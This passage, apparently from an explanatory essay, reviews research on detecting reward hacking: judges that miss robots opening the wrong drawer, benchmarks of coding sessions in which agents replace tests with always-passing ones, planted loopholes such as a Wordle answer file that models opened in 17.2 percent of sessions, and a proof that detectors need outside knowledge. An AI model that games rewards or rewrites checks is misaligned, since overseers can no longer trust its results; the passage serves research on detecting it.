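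A designer would probably have trusted this judge. It gave a successful run a higher score than a failed one 85 percent of the time. But most failed runs achieved almost nothing and were easy to mark down. Wrong drawers made up about 17 percent of the failures, and against those the judge was barely better than a coin toss, at 53.9 percent. The total is a weighted average:

0.17 × 53.9 + 0.83 × 91.4 ≈ 85 percent

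so the good performance on easy failures hid the bad performance on the ones that mattered.

Luo and colleagues derived a rule from this. Training makes a kind of failure more common if the judge scores it higher, on average, than the runs it would replace. Before training, wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.61, against 0.32 for all runs, so the rule predicts more wrong drawers. In a second task, stacking a cube, the researchers used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine of their studies, and they had made seven of the predictions beforehand.

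The check requires a few hundred runs labeled by outcome. A simulator can label them automatically, but for a physical robot Luo and colleagues suggest that a person watch the videos. A person can see an open drawer as easily as a circling boat. Automatic judging is harder to get right. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes another model for judging robots, even the strongest models of this kind often fail when they can't see everything, and the robots learn to exploit their mistakes, as the hovering hand did with human judges.

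### Reading transcripts

When the agent is a language model, another language model can read what it wrote and did. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a test set of 517 coding sessions, about half of them containing a hack. They generated the sessions with a model and had three software engineers check them. Following Pan and colleagues, they treated detection as a search for anomalies. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. (The score combines missed hacks and false alarms.)

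By October 2026, models were scoring higher. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data from eleven earlier collections and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six of those collections. The best model reached an AUROC of 96.2 percent, far above most of the figures for traffic and epidemics. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, though, because a program that replaces its own test with one that always passes leaves a readable line of code, while a car's acceleration is only a number.

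The best model correctly judged 80.2 percent of the examples in two collections of long sessions, in which an agent uses tools over many steps, and 96.1 percent of all other examples, including the short ones. Quan and colleagues caution that the long sessions differ from the rest in several ways, so length may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. They also trained a small model as a detector on five collections and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each collection held out in turn. The trained model did better than the untrained one in five of the six tests but much worse in the other, which suggests that it had partly learned the peculiarities of its training data.

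### Loopholes planted in advance

In every such test, a person or a model has to decide which runs contain an exploit, and both make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. In a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, they gave language models access to files, one of which contained the answer. The software recorded a hack whenever a model opened that file. Twelve models played 21 games with various planted loopholes and exploited a loophole in 17.2 percent of their sessions on average. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same method to command-line tasks.

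Planting loopholes removes the selection effect for those loopholes, since the software counts every use of them, whether or not anyone would find it odd. It doesn't help with loopholes that nobody planted, such as the Riverraid bug, which made the classic cases surprising.

A related method tests how quickly a detector notices that a model has begun to exploit its reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used six training runs with a hidden bias in the reward, for instance towards answers that praise themselves. Researchers identified the step at which each model began to exploit the bias, which ranged from 68 to 478, and withheld both the bias and the step from the detectors.

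### Why some outside knowledge is always necessary

Any detector that uses only the training record is limited in what it can find. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for models trained with an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the checker accepts the same 1,000 answers in two possible worlds, but all of them are correct in one world and 300 are wrong in the other. The rewards are identical, so the model learns the same things and its logs, graphs and internal settings are identical too. A detector that looks only at these will raise the alarm equally often in both worlds.

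The proof assumes that the detector has no information about correct answers except what the checker accepts. The good results with transcripts don't contradict it, because a language model has another basis for recognizing an honest solution. People in the classic cases also had knowledge beyond what the checker accepted. Feldt thought that stopping an aircraft was too hard a problem to solve in a few generations, Ofria knew that his organisms couldn't get faster, and everyone who watches the CoastRunners boat knows that racers are supposed to finish the race.

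When a detector has no such knowledge, someone has to supply it. Moya and colleagues supplied it through audits, which show whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, and a correction based on the audits reversed the decline.
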